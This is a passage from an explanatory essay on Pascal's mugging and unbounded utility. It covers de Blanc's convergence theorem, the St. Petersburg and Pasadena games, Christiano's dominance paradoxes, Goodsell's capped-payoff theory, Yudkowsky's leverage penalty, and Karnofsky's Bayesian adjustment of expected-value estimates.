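$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \frac{3}{4^i} \times 2^i = 3\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{8} + \cdots\right) = 3.$$

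The arithmetic is correct, but the list leaves out most of the computable functions that fit the evidence. One commenter described a function that agrees with world 4 on every input tested so far and differs from it on every other input. De Blanc's agent must also give this function a positive probability, and the post's author conceded the point.

Another commenter observed that the failed counterexample would succeed if we could give probability zero to hypotheses supported only by the fact that nobody has ruled them out, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold on every day except October 21, 2011. Few people would object to excluding that one, but the agent has to exclude infinitely many hypotheses, and some of them may be short and otherwise plausible.

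She can also get a finite answer without excluding any computable hypothesis, as long as she gives up the floor. A commenter suggested dividing each hypothesis's probability by its utility. A version that works for every button gives the hypothesis from program $n$ a weight of $2^{-n}$ divided by $1 + u_n$, where $u_n$ is the largest absolute utility that the hypothesis assigns to any of the first $n$ buttons. For button $k$, each program from number $k$ onward then contributes at most $2^{-n}$. The earlier programs contribute finitely many finite terms, so the whole sum converges. (The weights have to be scaled up to add up to 1, which only multiplies the result by a constant.)

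These weights are all positive, but they have no computable positive lower bound. To find the divisor, a program would have to run program $n$ on the first $n$ buttons, and program $n$ might never finish. One commenter therefore thought it easy to "oversell" the theorem. The complaint is fair if someone presents the theorem as a result about all open-minded agents, but it does apply to the universal prior.

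When no utility is negative, an agent's expected utilities stay finite after any finite amount of evidence if they start finite. *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* extends this to negative utilities, provided the sum of probability times the absolute value of utility is finite under the prior.

### Utility equal to Kolmogorov complexity

If the agent's utility is bounded, every expected utility is finite. De Blanc called bounding utility perhaps the simplest way out, but he also suggested using an uncomputable utility function. His example is an agent that values each sequence of perceptions at its Kolmogorov complexity, so it prefers experiences that no short program could reproduce. This utility function has no upper limit, but de Blanc states without proof that the expected utility of any policy is finite.

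Under de Blanc's sample prior, the expected complexity of the sequence is finite, at least for policies that a program can carry out. The policy and the environment together determine the sequence. If the environment is program number $i$, the complexity of the sequence is at most about $2\log_2 i$ bits for specifying the environment, plus a constant for the policy. The weights fall as $2^{-i}$, and the sum of $2^{-i}\log_2 i$ is about 0.73, so the expected complexity is finite.

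Under the universal prior it is infinite. Consider the environments that show $N$ binary digits and then zeros forever. There are $2^N$ of them. Describing one takes at most about $N$ bits for the digits and $K(N)$ bits for the number $N$, so each has a weight of at least about $2^{-N-K(N)}$, and together they have at least about $2^{-K(N)}$. Nearly all of these sequences have a complexity of about $N$ or more. Together the environments therefore add at least about

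$$N \times 2^{-K(N)}$$

utils to the expected utility. If $N$ is $2^j$, then $K(N)$ is at most about $2\log_2 j$, and the contribution is at least about $2^j/j^2$, which grows without limit.

Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proved the corresponding result for finite strings, that the sum of $K(s) \times 2^{-K(s)}$ over all strings $s$ is infinite. The proof is short. Suppose the sum were some finite number $d$. Dividing every term by $d$ would then give weights that add up to 1 and that a program could approximate from below. The universal prior is at least a fixed fraction, say $1/c$, of any such set of weights, so

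$$\frac{K(s)}{d}\,2^{-K(s)} \;\le\; c \times 2^{-K(s)}$$

for every string. No string could then have a complexity above $cd$, which is false because complexity has no upper limit.

Tadaki's theorem also covers functions that grow much more slowly than complexity. The sum is still infinite if we replace $K(s)$ by its logarithm, rounded down, or by the logarithm of its logarithm. De Blanc's exception therefore fails for the kind of prior he was mainly discussing, and it still fails if we make the agent care less about complexity in any such computable way.

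Some unbounded utility functions have finite expectations under the universal prior, but they must grow extraordinarily slowly. Let $T(n)$ be the prior probability of getting at least $n$ happy days, and suppose an agent values $n$ happy days at $\log_2(1/T(n))$ utils. The chance of getting $s$ utils or more is then at most $2^{-s}$, so her expected utility is at most about 1.44 utils before she sees any evidence. Her utility is unbounded because $T(n)$ approaches zero. But if a million bits are enough to describe a world that delivers 3^^^^3 happy days, she values those days at no more than a million utils. In practice, she would behave much like someone with bounded utility.

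### Continuous utility functions

Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's rewards with a much wider class of utility functions, but they require these functions to be continuous, so two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. Without this condition there may be no best policy, even if utility is bounded. In their example, the agent gets a reward of $1 - 1/t$ if it first takes a certain action at step $t$, and nothing if it never does. Whichever step the agent chooses, it would get more by waiting one more step, so no policy is best.

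De Blanc's theorem also doesn't apply to their agent, because its utility function is continuous. Continuity means that every infinite history has a finite beginning after which its utility can vary by less than 1. If there are only finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, a finite number of these beginnings covers every possible history. Each beginning sets an upper bound on the utility of the histories that share it, and the highest of these bounds applies to the whole function.

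The same reasoning applies to the utility functions that de Blanc's 2009 paper calls computable, because a program must be able to approximate their value ever more closely by reading more of the sequence. If the agent sees the world through a camera with a fixed number of pixels, only finitely many images are possible, so every utility function that is computable in this sense is bounded and its expected utilities are finite.

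The theorem still applies to agents with such a camera if their utility function is discontinuous. For example, the function could count the happy days before the first unhappy day and give an endless run of happy days some arbitrary finite value. However many happy days the agent has seen, its observations put no upper limit on its utility, so the function isn't continuous. But once an unhappy day arrives, a program can compute the exact count. Since the count can be arbitrarily large, the function is computably unbounded from above, and every policy has infinite expected utility.

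## What happens to choice when expected utilities diverge

Suppose an agent with unbounded utility can pull a drowning child out of a pond or walk past. The rescue would add 20,000 happy days to the world. But if the St. Petersburg simulator gives both acts infinite expected utility, the extra 20,000 utils don't change the totals. The acts tie, so expected utility theory permits her to walk past.

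The AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines a gamble with a 1 percent chance of playing the St. Petersburg game and a 99 percent chance of a billion years of torture. Its expected utility is infinite, and stays infinite if the two percentages are swapped, so an agent that ranks gambles by expected utility should be indifferent between the two versions.

Infinite expectations can also arise without simulators. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) points out that uncertainty about a constant risk of extinction is enough. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 percent. Humanity would last 100 years on average at 1 percent and 1,000 years at 0.1 percent. Risks between 0.1 and 1 percent add about 230 years to the overall expectation, risks between 0.01 and 0.1 percent add another 230, and each further tenfold step down adds the same amount, so the expectation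 is infinite. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that our actual evidence leaves the expected value of humanity's future undefined.

### The Pasadena game

If good and bad payoffs are both unbounded, two acts may not even tie. In 2004 Harris Nover and Alan Hájek described the Pasadena game, in which someone again tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss $k$, the player wins $2^k/k$ utils when $k$ is odd and loses that amount when $k$ is even.

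| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff in utils | Probability × payoff | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | about 2.67 | 1/3 | about 0.83 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 | about 0.58 |

These are the terms of the series from *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* with their signs reversed, so the total again depends on the order of addition. The total approaches about 0.69 when the terms are added in the order of the tosses.

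Rearranging the terms can produce any other total, because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. To reach 100, we can add positive terms until the total passes 100, then one negative term, then positive terms until it passes 100 again, and so on. The terms shrink toward zero, so the total settles at 100.

Expected utility theory defines a gamble's value by its outcomes and their probabilities, which have no inherent order. The order of the coin tosses is therefore no reason to favor 0.69. The same payoffs and probabilities could come from one dart thrown at a line, with the winning and losing stretches in any arrangement.

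An agent who gives some probability to a simulator playing the Pasadena game therefore has no expected utility for any act. The theory doesn't rank the rescue above, below or equal to walking past.

### Comparing acts outcome by outcome

The rescue still looks like an easy case, since it makes the world 20,000 utils better however the coin lands. *Unbounded Utility* (Goodsell 2023) gives a similar example, a "sweetened" St. Petersburg game that pays 1 util more than the original for every result. The sweetened game is clearly better, although both games have infinite expected utility. So perhaps we should compare two acts by averaging the difference in utility between them across all possible cases.

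Comparing the two acts by their average difference in utility gives the right answer about the child only if both acts make the simulator's game equally likely. Suppose the rescue makes the game less likely by $10^{-30}$. The average difference then includes $10^{-30}$ times the expected utility of a St. Petersburg game, which is infinite, so walking past comes out infinitely better. Nobody knows what simulators like, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if two different acts made the game exactly equally likely.

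There is another problem, which Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, illustrate with three gambles. Ticket Z is an ordinary St. Petersburg ticket. A separate fair coin decides the other two:

- Ticket X pays twice what Z pays if the separate coin lands heads, and 2 utils if it lands tails.
- Ticket Y pays 2 utils if the separate coin lands heads, and twice what Z pays if it lands tails.

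X, Y and Z are all St. Petersburg tickets, each with a half chance of paying 2 utils, a quarter chance of paying 4, and so on. But X and Y together always pay 2 utils more than twice what Z pays. An agent who ranks gambles by their differences therefore cannot value all three tickets equally, even though they offer the same prizes at the same odds.

### A lottery that is better than itself

In 2022 Christiano proved that the trouble doesn't come from the arithmetic of infinity. His proof has no utility function in it, only an agent's preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. It doesn't assume that she can compare every pair of lotteries or that her preferences are transitive. It shows that three conditions are inconsistent:

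1. **Antisymmetry.** She never prefers A to B and also B to A.
2. **Unbounded utilities.** There is an endless list of outcomes $x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots$ in which $x_1$ is better than $x_0$, and each later outcome is more than twice as good as the one before, measured from $x_0$. She therefore always prefers a coin toss between $x_0$ and the next outcome on the list to the present outcome for certain.
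3. **Dominance.** Suppose she prefers lottery $B_1$ to $A_1$, $B_2$ to $A_2$, and so on without end. Then she prefers a mixture of all the $B$s to a mixture of all the $A$s with the same probabilities.

Values of 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on would satisfy the second condition. The lottery $L$ gives $x_0$ with probability 1/2, $x_1$ with probability 1/4, $x_2$ with probability 1/8, and so on. We then replace each prize in $L$ with a coin toss between $x_0$ and the next prize.

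| Prize in $L$ | Its probability | Probability that moves to $x_0$ | Probability that moves to the next prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 to $x_1$ |
| $x_1$ | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 to $x_2$ |
| $x_2$ | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/16 to $x_3$ |
| $x_3$ | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/32 to $x_4$ |

She prefers every replacement to the prize it replaces, so by dominance she prefers the new lottery to $L$. But the third column adds up to 1/2, and the fourth gives 1/4 to $x_1$, 1/8 to $x_2$ and so on, so the new lottery is $L$. She therefore prefers $L$ to itself, which antisymmetry rules out.

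The philosophers Beckstead and Thomas use a very similar argument to show that every theory must be reckless, timid or intransitive.

Christiano also gives a more intuitive version. An agent plays the St. Petersburg game and wins 1,024 utils. Someone offers to exchange the prize for a 50% chance of playing a new game. She should accept, because even if the new game stopped after 3,000 tosses, a 50% chance of playing it would be worth 1,500 utils. The same reasoning works for any prize she could win, so she might as well agree to the exchange before she sees her prize. But then a 50% chance of playing the game is at least as good as playing it for certain, and the same argument applies to a one-in-a-million chance.

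This version requires only a weaker form of dominance, in which "at least as good" replaces "better". But it also assumes transitivity and assumes that a 50% chance of something good is worse than getting it for certain.

### When losses are unbounded too

The usual response is to give up dominance and treat all infinitely good lotteries as equal or incomparable. Christiano's second result makes this harder to accept, because its dominance condition compares lotteries only with one fixed outcome, $x_0$: if every lottery in a mixture is better than $x_0$, so is the mixture, and likewise for worse. The result also requires a stronger assumption about value, that outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good.

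Take a coin game that pays 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, depending on when the first heads comes. Multiplying the payoffs by their probabilities gives

$$\frac{1}{2},\; -\frac{3}{4},\; \frac{9}{8},\; -\frac{27}{16},\; \frac{81}{32},\; \ldots$$

If we group the tosses as 1–2, 3–4 and so on, every group has a negative total, starting with −1/4 and −9/16. The game is then a mixture of bad gambles, and so worse than nothing. If we instead leave the first toss on its own and group the rest as 2–3, 4–5 and so on, every group has a positive total, starting with 1/2, 3/8 and 27/32, and the game is better than nothing.

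Christiano at first thought that someone committed to unbounded utility should stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty, rather than give up this second kind of dominance. He later became more sympathetic to giving it up. One commenter replied that every theory gives strange results in St. Petersburg cases, so strangeness is weak evidence against any of them. That is fair, but Christiano's results are contradictions, so anyone who keeps unbounded utility has to say which condition is false.

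### Lin's wasted journey

Russell and Isaacs (2020) describe in *Infinite Prospects* what can happen to someone who violates dominance. Lin values every dollar equally and holds a St. Petersburg ticket. A stranger across town offers her a ticket for a separate game, plus 100 dollars, in exchange for hers. The ride costs only 50 dollars, so she goes. At the door she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid 16 dollars. Her own is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home 50 dollars poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had paid, so she was certain to end up worse off than if she had stayed at home.

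Lin could foresee this and not go. But suppose the stranger is coming to her. He will tell her what her own ticket has paid and offer to exchange it for his if she adds 100 dollars. Lin knows she will accept, however much hers has paid. She doesn't want to make that exchange now, so she pays 50 dollars to keep him away. She has paid to avoid information, when she could have listened for free and refused the exchange.

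Russell and Isaacs trace both mistakes to Lin's violation of the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if she would prefer one option no matter how some question was answered, she should already prefer it, even if the question has infinitely many possible answers. The version for finitely many answers is a foundation of expected utility theory, and they argue that the same reasons support both versions.

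I find no easy way to separate the two versions, but the infinite one is hard to accept because it implies that no series of prospects can keep doubling in value forever. Pascal would therefore have to change his utility function before he met the mugger. Russell and Isaacs admit that they are "not sure what to think."

### Restricting the lotteries

All of these problems require a lottery with infinitely many outcomes. The post *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* notes that the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern allow unbounded utility. The conflict arises only when the agent must also rank infinite lotteries by their expected utility. She could avoid it by considering only finitely many outcomes at a time, or only lotteries with finite expectations. Some commenters on Christiano's post hoped a leverage penalty would keep expectations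 finite.

Christiano doubts that the first restriction is possible. Even if each of his decisions had finitely many outcomes, he might face infinitely many decisions, and his parents' choices about how to raise him affected all of them. Goodsell objects to both restrictions. If value depends on the number of happy lives, a finite expectation is a claim about how many lives there will be, much like a claim about how much gold the universe contains. Decision theory seems unlikely to settle such questions.

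Neither restriction protects Pascal. The mugger's offer has two outcomes and an expected surplus of 99 utils, so Pascal should pay.

The philosophers Martin Smith and Frank Hong restrict lotteries in a way that might help Pascal. They hold that whatever an agent knows has probability 1, and that she always knows some limits on what could happen. If Pascal knows that the mugger is lying, he can keep his wallet. Goodsell replies with a dartboard divided into infinitely many regions, each with some chance of being hit. Suppose a gamble yields 1 util divided by the probability of the region hit. Each region then adds 1 util to the gamble's expected utility, which is therefore infinite. To rule it out, Smith and Hong would need a reason why nobody could face such a gamble.

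### Giving up infinite dominance

Goodsell's *Decision Theory Unbound* (2024) instead keeps unbounded utility and drops the Countable Sure Thing Principle, retaining only the finite version. The theory also requires that gambles with the same odds of the same prizes are equally good, that shifting probability to better outcomes is always an improvement, and that any two gambles are comparable. Goodsell proves that these principles are consistent.

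The core of the proof is a way of ranking gambles by capping their payoffs. The method replaces every payoff above some limit $t$ with $t$, and every payoff below $-t$ with $-t$, then calculates the expected utility. One gamble is better than another if its capped expected utility is higher for every sufficiently large $t$. With a cap of 1,024 utils, the St. Petersburg game is worth 11 utils and a 50% chance of playing it is worth 5.5. Raising the cap increases both values, but the full game's stays higher.

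Capping payoffs doesn't rank every pair of options. One example is a game that pays −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on. As the cap rises, the game's capped value keeps moving back and forth between −1/3 and −2/3. The game is therefore worse than a sure loss of 0.3 utils and better than a sure loss of 0.7, but capping doesn't determine how it compares with a sure loss of 0.5. Goodsell's full theory requires the game and the 0.5 loss to be comparable, but doesn't determine how they compare.

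Under the theory, the agent should rescue the child if the simulator's game is equally likely either way. Pascal should also pay, because the theory implies ordinary expected utility theory for gambles with finitely many outcomes. If one act makes the St. Petersburg game $10^{-30}$ more likely than another act does, the theory ranks the first act higher, whatever finite good the second could secure. The theory restores the ability to choose, but tiny differences in the simulator's behavior can decide every choice.

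### Stochastic dominance

Stochastic dominance is a more cautious rule. It ranks one gamble above another only when the first is at least as likely to reach each level of utility and more likely to reach some. *Infinite Ethics 101* (Sempere, 2022) uses it to rank two gambles with infinite expected values, one of which is always twice as likely as the other to reach a given prize. The rule also ranks a St. Petersburg ticket above a 50% chance of getting one.

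Dominance reasoning alone permits Pascal either to keep his wallet or to pay, because neither act dominates the other. He is more likely to avoid losing a util if he keeps his wallet, but more likely to gain a quadrillion utils if he pays.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that the rule becomes more demanding once we include the agent's uncertainty about everything else she cares about. Suppose Pascal's uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, and is independent of the mugger's honesty. Paying still doesn't dominate if half the probability lies within $10^{10}$ utils of the center, but it does if that distance is $10^{17}$ utils. With the wider distribution, losing one util barely lowers his chance of reaching any given level, and the small chance of gaining $10^{18}$ utils raises it by more.

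So the answer depends on whose happiness Pascal cares about. If he values only his own remaining life, perhaps 10,000 days, he may keep his wallet. But ten billion people would enjoy $10^{17}$ happy days in about 27,000 years, and someone who cares about the whole human future could easily be that uncertain about how many happy days it will contain.

Sempere suggests extending the rule by ignoring a finite number of comparisons that go the other way. The extended rule would rank more gambles, but only by their most extreme payoffs, so the simulator would again determine every choice.

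### Infinite values

Ord tries to keep numerical expectations by using the hyperreals, which include infinite numbers of many sizes. A sum's value depends on its whole sequence of running totals. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ... has running totals 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Ord calls its value $\omega$. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + ... is then $2\omega$, and adding 7 to one term makes a sum exactly 7 larger. A half chance of playing the St. Petersburg game is worth half as much as the game, and rescuing a child is better than walking past if it leaves the chance of playing the game unchanged.

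The order of addition still matters. The St. Petersburg game is worth $\omega$ if its expected utility is added up toss by toss. Ord adds it up by going through the possible utilities 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, most of which contribute nothing, and gets the much smaller infinity $\lfloor \log_2 \omega \rfloor$, the logarithm rounded down. Under his method, doubling every prize gives a game worth 2 utils less than twice the original, because each prize now comes later in the sum. Even the sign of the total can depend on an arbitrary choice in the construction of the hyperreals, as it does for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ..., whose running totals swing ever more widely between positive and negative.

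Christiano's proof doesn't use numbers, so adopting a richer number system doesn't avoid its conclusion. Suppose Lin owns something worth $\lfloor \log_2 \omega \rfloor$. Under Ord's theory, she is indifferent between keeping it and exchanging it for a St. Petersburg ticket, even though the ticket is certain to pay a finite prize and she is certain to regret the exchange. Ord's best guess is that we should abandon the principle this violates when infinities are involved.

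Using hyperreals doesn't change Pascal's decision, since his expected gain from paying is still 99 utils. Ord accepts that the theory is fanatical about infinite payoffs, and cites Bostrom's dialogue as evidence that finite payoffs raise the same problem. He suggests that the answer may lie in limits on what morality can demand, so that Pascal would be allowed to refuse even though paying would be better. That might excuse him from helping the orphans of the Seventh Dimension, but it doesn't explain why he should turn down a thousand quadrillion happy days of his own.

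## Lowering the prior probability of large effects

Under most theories that repair or replace expected utility, Pascal still pays the mugger, because these theories don't change his credence in the mugger's promise. Another approach keeps expected utility but lowers that credence, so that it falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows. Such a prior is hard to justify on grounds other than the wish to avoid paying.

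### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson argued that the victim's own position is a reason to assign the mugger's claim a low prior probability. If the mugger is honest, the lives of 3^^^3 people depend on the victim's decision about five dollars. Almost nobody in a universe with that many people can have such influence, so the victim is unlikely to have it.

*Pascal’s Muggle* turns this into a rule, which Yudkowsky calls a leverage penalty. Assume that at most ten decisions can each largely settle a person's fate, and that at most ten people can share responsibility for each decision. Then at most 100 people control any one person's fate. Suppose a universe contains $M$ people, and $D$ of them each control the fates of $X$ people. Adding up everyone's control gives $D \times X \le 100M$, so the share of people with that much control is

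$$\frac{D}{M} \le \frac{100}{X}.$$

Someone who doesn't yet know which person she is should therefore give herself at most a $100/X$ chance of controlling $X$ fates. Combined with the universal prior, a hypothesis $h$ that puts $X$ lives in her hands contributes at most

$$2^{-K(h)} \times \frac{100}{X} \times X = 100 \times 2^{-K(h)}$$

lives to her expectation. The number of lives has dropped out. Since the weights $2^{-K(h)}$ add up to no more than 1, all the hypotheses together contribute at most 100 lives.

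The formula still needs the complexity weight. Without it, the victim might put the chance of saving 3^^^3 people at exactly 1/3^^^3, which makes the offer a bargain at five dollars for one expected life. Yudkowsky imagines her negotiating it down to a penny for 3^^^3/500 lives. She would also expect to save one life from the chance of saving 3^^^3 + 1 people, another from the chance of saving 3^^^3 + 2, and so on forever. But if the mugger's story takes a million bits to describe, the combined penalty makes his offer worth at most about $10^{-301{,}028}$ lives.

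A bystander who overhears the offer should also doubt it, even though she has no decision to make, because people within earshot of a decision with such large effects are nearly as rare as the people who make one.

The penalty does leave room for very large stakes. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies within our reach could one day support $10^{80}$ centuries of life, and that this depends on the hundred billion or so humans who have lived on Earth. The prior probability of being one of those humans is about $10^{-68}$. Overcoming it takes about 226 bits of evidence, and a person gets that almost at once by looking around, since hardly any of those later centuries would look like life on early Earth. (This assumes that few of them contain simulations of early Earth.)

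### What a miracle would prove

Yudkowsky's main worry about the penalty is that a victim who watched the sky tear open would still refuse to believe the mugger's number. To believe a promise of $10^{10^{100}}$ lives, she would need roughly $3 \times 10^{100}$ bits of evidence. No human can take in that much, so her tiny prior works in practice like a prior of zero. He calls such a person a Pascal's Muggle, after the people in Harry Potter who have no magic.

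Hanson's reasoning makes her refusal less stubborn than it looks. Suppose one person in $10^{50}$ hallucinates a torn sky and an offer like the mugger's. A universe with $10^{10^{100}}$ people would then contain an enormous number who have that hallucination, but at most 100 who really control everyone's fate. Someone who sees the torn sky should therefore conclude that she is hallucinating, or at least that the mugger's number is false.

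The physicist whose dark-energy equations would let our descendants create $10^{10^{100}}$ people has less reason to reject them than Yudkowsky's story suggests. The penalty applies to the combination of the equations, a future in which our descendants use them, and her own place at the beginning of that future, not to the equations alone. She can accept the equations if she thinks that humanity will probably die out before using them, or that she is living in a later simulation of early Earth. It is still odd that she could learn either of these things from a calculation about dark energy.

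Yudkowsky later noticed that the victim's actions are more reasonable than her beliefs. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times likelier if the mugger is honest. Her credence rises from 1/3^^^3 to a billion times that, and the offer is now worth

$$\frac{10^9}{3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3} \times 3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3 = 10^9 \text{ lives.}$$

She hands over the five dollars, though she is still almost certain the mugger is lying. She would have valued an offer of 3^^^4 lives exactly as much, because only the strength of the evidence matters. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky admits that this seems "overly clever", though he knows of no better prior.

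His figure of a billion lives leaves out the complexity weight. If the story takes a million bits to describe, the offer is still worth far less than one life even after the sky tears open, and she should keep her money until she has roughly a million bits of evidence for the story. Yudkowsky allows human senses a megabit per second, so she could in principle receive that much evidence in a second, and a sufficiently detailed miracle would still persuade her to pay.

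### Rewards that escape the count

Bostrom's mugger offers happy days to Pascal himself, so the penalty can't come from dividing by the number of people affected. It can be extended to this case by counting days instead. If Pascal is going to live for 1,000 quadrillion days, he meets the mugger on only one of them, and it would be a remarkable coincidence for today to be that day. Yudkowsky allows for something like this when he suggests counting "causal nodes", the separate events in a network of causes and effects, instead of people.

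The mugger can then offer more intense happiness. A single day as good as 1,000 quadrillion ordinary days involves only one person and one day, so a penalty based on the number of people or days does not reduce its probability. The defender of the penalty has to claim that more intense happiness always involves proportionally more causal nodes. That might be true of brains, but Hanson's argument does not show it.

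Christiano raised a different objection. If one universe could contain 3^^^3 people who depend on a single decision, another could contain 3^^^3 people in ordinary situations who all make similar choices. For example, a short program could run our whole world 3^^^3 times. Nobody in it would have unusual leverage, so the penalty wouldn't apply. Yet if every copy of an agent reasons in the same way, they will all rescue a drowning child or all walk past.

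Whether an agent's expected effect is finite depends on what she counts as the effect of her choice. Suppose she saves a child in a world that a program runs 3^^^3 times. If she counts only what her own act causes, she saves one child, and her expected effect stays finite. If she also counts what her copies do, she saves 3^^^3 children, and including programs that run the world even more times makes her expected effect infinite. But this doesn't obviously help the mugger, because in such worlds the stakes of whatever else she might do with five dollars rise too.

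### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for a skeptical prior on more ordinary grounds. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, which is the safer choice. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adds ten imaginary reviews, each rated at the site's average of 3.66 stars, to each beer's real ones. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

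Karnofsky treats the mugger's claim as a very unreliable review. Suppose experience has taught someone that the values of her actions follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mugger now claims that paying him is worth $X$. The claim is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of $X$ too. Bayes' theorem gives an average of the prior mean and the claim, each weighted by one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

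$$\frac{0 \times 1 + X \times \frac{1}{X^2}}{1 + \frac{1}{X^2}} = \frac{X}{X^2 + 1}$$

The last column of the table shows a cruder method that Karnofsky rejects, which assumes a 99.99 percent chance that the claim is worthless.

| Claimed value $X$ | Karnofsky's adjusted value | Value after a 99.99% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | about 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | about 0.001 | 0.1 |
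| 1,000,000 | about 0.000001 | 100 |

A large enough claim always overcomes the flat discount, even though the discount looks cautious. Under Karnofsky's formula, raising the claim beyond 1 always makes paying less attractive. A threat to harm one person should therefore carry more weight than a threat to harm 100, which matches his intuitions.

The adjusted value depends almost entirely on the shape of the prior. Because the error is as large as the claim, the mugger's statement favors a true value of $X$ over a true value of 0 by a factor of only about 1.65. This is almost no evidence, so the victim relies on her prior. Suppose we keep the same error but replace the bell curve with a prior on which the probability of a value of at least $v$ is $1/\sqrt{v}$, for $v$ of 1 or more. The adjusted value is then about 64 for a claim of 1,000 and about 2,100 for a claim of a million, so the mugger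 can win again by raising his offer.

A prior that falls more slowly than a bell curve can also stop the mugger. If the probability of a value of at least $v$ falls as $1/v^{1.5}$, the adjusted value settles near 3, the mean of that prior, however large the claim. Karnofsky later wrote that the crucial question is whether the probability of having at least a given impact falls faster than the impact rises.

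### Whether experience supports the prior

Steven Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, objects that using a bell curve as the prior requires far more confidence than anyone's experience can justify. A value ten standard deviations from the mean has a probability density about $10^{22}$ times lower than that of the mean. To test whether anyone believes in such a prior, Kaas imagines a magic coin that always lands heads if a claim of enormous value is true and is otherwise fair. Most people would start to believe the claim after a few dozen heads in a row. On Karnofsky's prior, it takes about 72 heads to make a value of 10 as credible as a value of 0, and about 721,000 heads for a value of 1,000, which would take more than eight days at one toss per second.

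A normal prior also conflicts with what has already happened. Kaas quotes Carl Shulman, who points out that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending on saving lives in rich ones. Under a normal prior, a charity has a chance of one in hundreds of billions of being more than seven standard deviations above the median. Shulman also derived from this prior the absurd prediction that humanity is doomed. If humanity survives to build a lasting civilization, some past efforts, such as tracking asteroids, were immensely valuable for their cost, but under a normal prior practically nothing is that valuable.

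Karnofsky suggested that the argument also works with a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. This less extreme prior also stops the mugger. If the logarithm has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error in the logarithm is as large as the claimed logarithm, the adjusted value approaches about 1.65 as the claim grows. In the comments on GiveWell's post, Toby Ord agreed that raw estimates need adjusting but said that neither distribution is right for the mugger.

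The disagreement is about how much life experience can tell us about unfamiliar situations. Kaas compares Karnofsky's victim to someone who has seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere. She can reasonably expect the first swan she sees in the southern hemisphere to be white, but she can't put the chance of another color at one in a million. Ordinary decisions are similarly poor evidence about simulators, or about effects that last longer than a human lifetime. Karnofsky concedes that priors are hard to justify formally, and that trusting one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants.

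A less rigid prior could avoid some of these problems. In one of Kaas's examples, a million dollars spent on charity always saves at least 10 lives, and the probability of saving at least n lives falls in proportion to 1/n^1.5. The chance of saving at least 1,000 lives is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of saving at least 100,000 is 1 in a million. Ordinary evidence can overcome such odds. A traveler who meets an acquaintance in a foreign country soon becomes sure who it is, even if the prior odds against the meeting were billions to one. This prior has a finite mean, so it also protects Pascal against ever larger offers. But experience of ordinary charities doesn't show that the exponent stays above 1 all the way to 3^^^3, and the universal prior's tail falls much more slowly.

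### Penalizing computation

Yudkowsky's original post considers penalizing hypotheses for the time and memory they need. The simplest version divides the weight of each program by the number of steps it runs. Simulating $N$ happy lives takes at least $N$ steps, so a program of $L$ bits contributes at most

$$\frac{2^{-L}}{N} \times N = 2^{-L}$$

lives. Hänni's program, which simulates one happy life m^^^m times, then adds almost nothing. The sum over all programs is finite, and no assumption about the agent's place in the world is necessary.

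Dividing an outcome's prior probability by its running time works only if utility can't grow faster than running time. Suppose the $n$th outcome on an agent's list takes about $n$ steps to produce and is worth 10^^n utils to her. Dividing by $n$ barely reduces a number that large, so the expected utility still diverges.

Yudkowsky called the penalty "a hack that solves the problem" and asked whether it was true. An agent who believed in it would have to wonder whether the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, which would take far less memory than real galaxies. She might even conclude that the universe is a rough simulation of her own mind.

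Quantum mechanics makes this objection especially strong. A program that stores the full quantum state of 300 particles, each with two basic states, needs $2^{300}$ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Storing the full state of the Earth's roughly $10^{50}$ atoms would take at least $2^{10^{50}}$ numbers, for a penalty of at least $10^{50}$ bits. Yudkowsky's generous limit on the evidence in a human lifetime is only about $3 \times 10^{26}$ bits. So the agent would have to prefer a program with a smaller penalty that only fakes the results of experiments, however many experiments quantum mechanics predicted correctly. The leverage penalty avoids this because it lets her believe in a vast universe as long as she doesn't control it.

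### Dividing by the stakes

The most direct method penalizes high stakes as such. For each hypothesis $h$, let $s(h)$ be the difference in expected utility between the best and the worst that the agent could do if $h$ were true. The new prior is proportional to

$$\frac{2^{-K(h)}}{1 + s(h)}.$$

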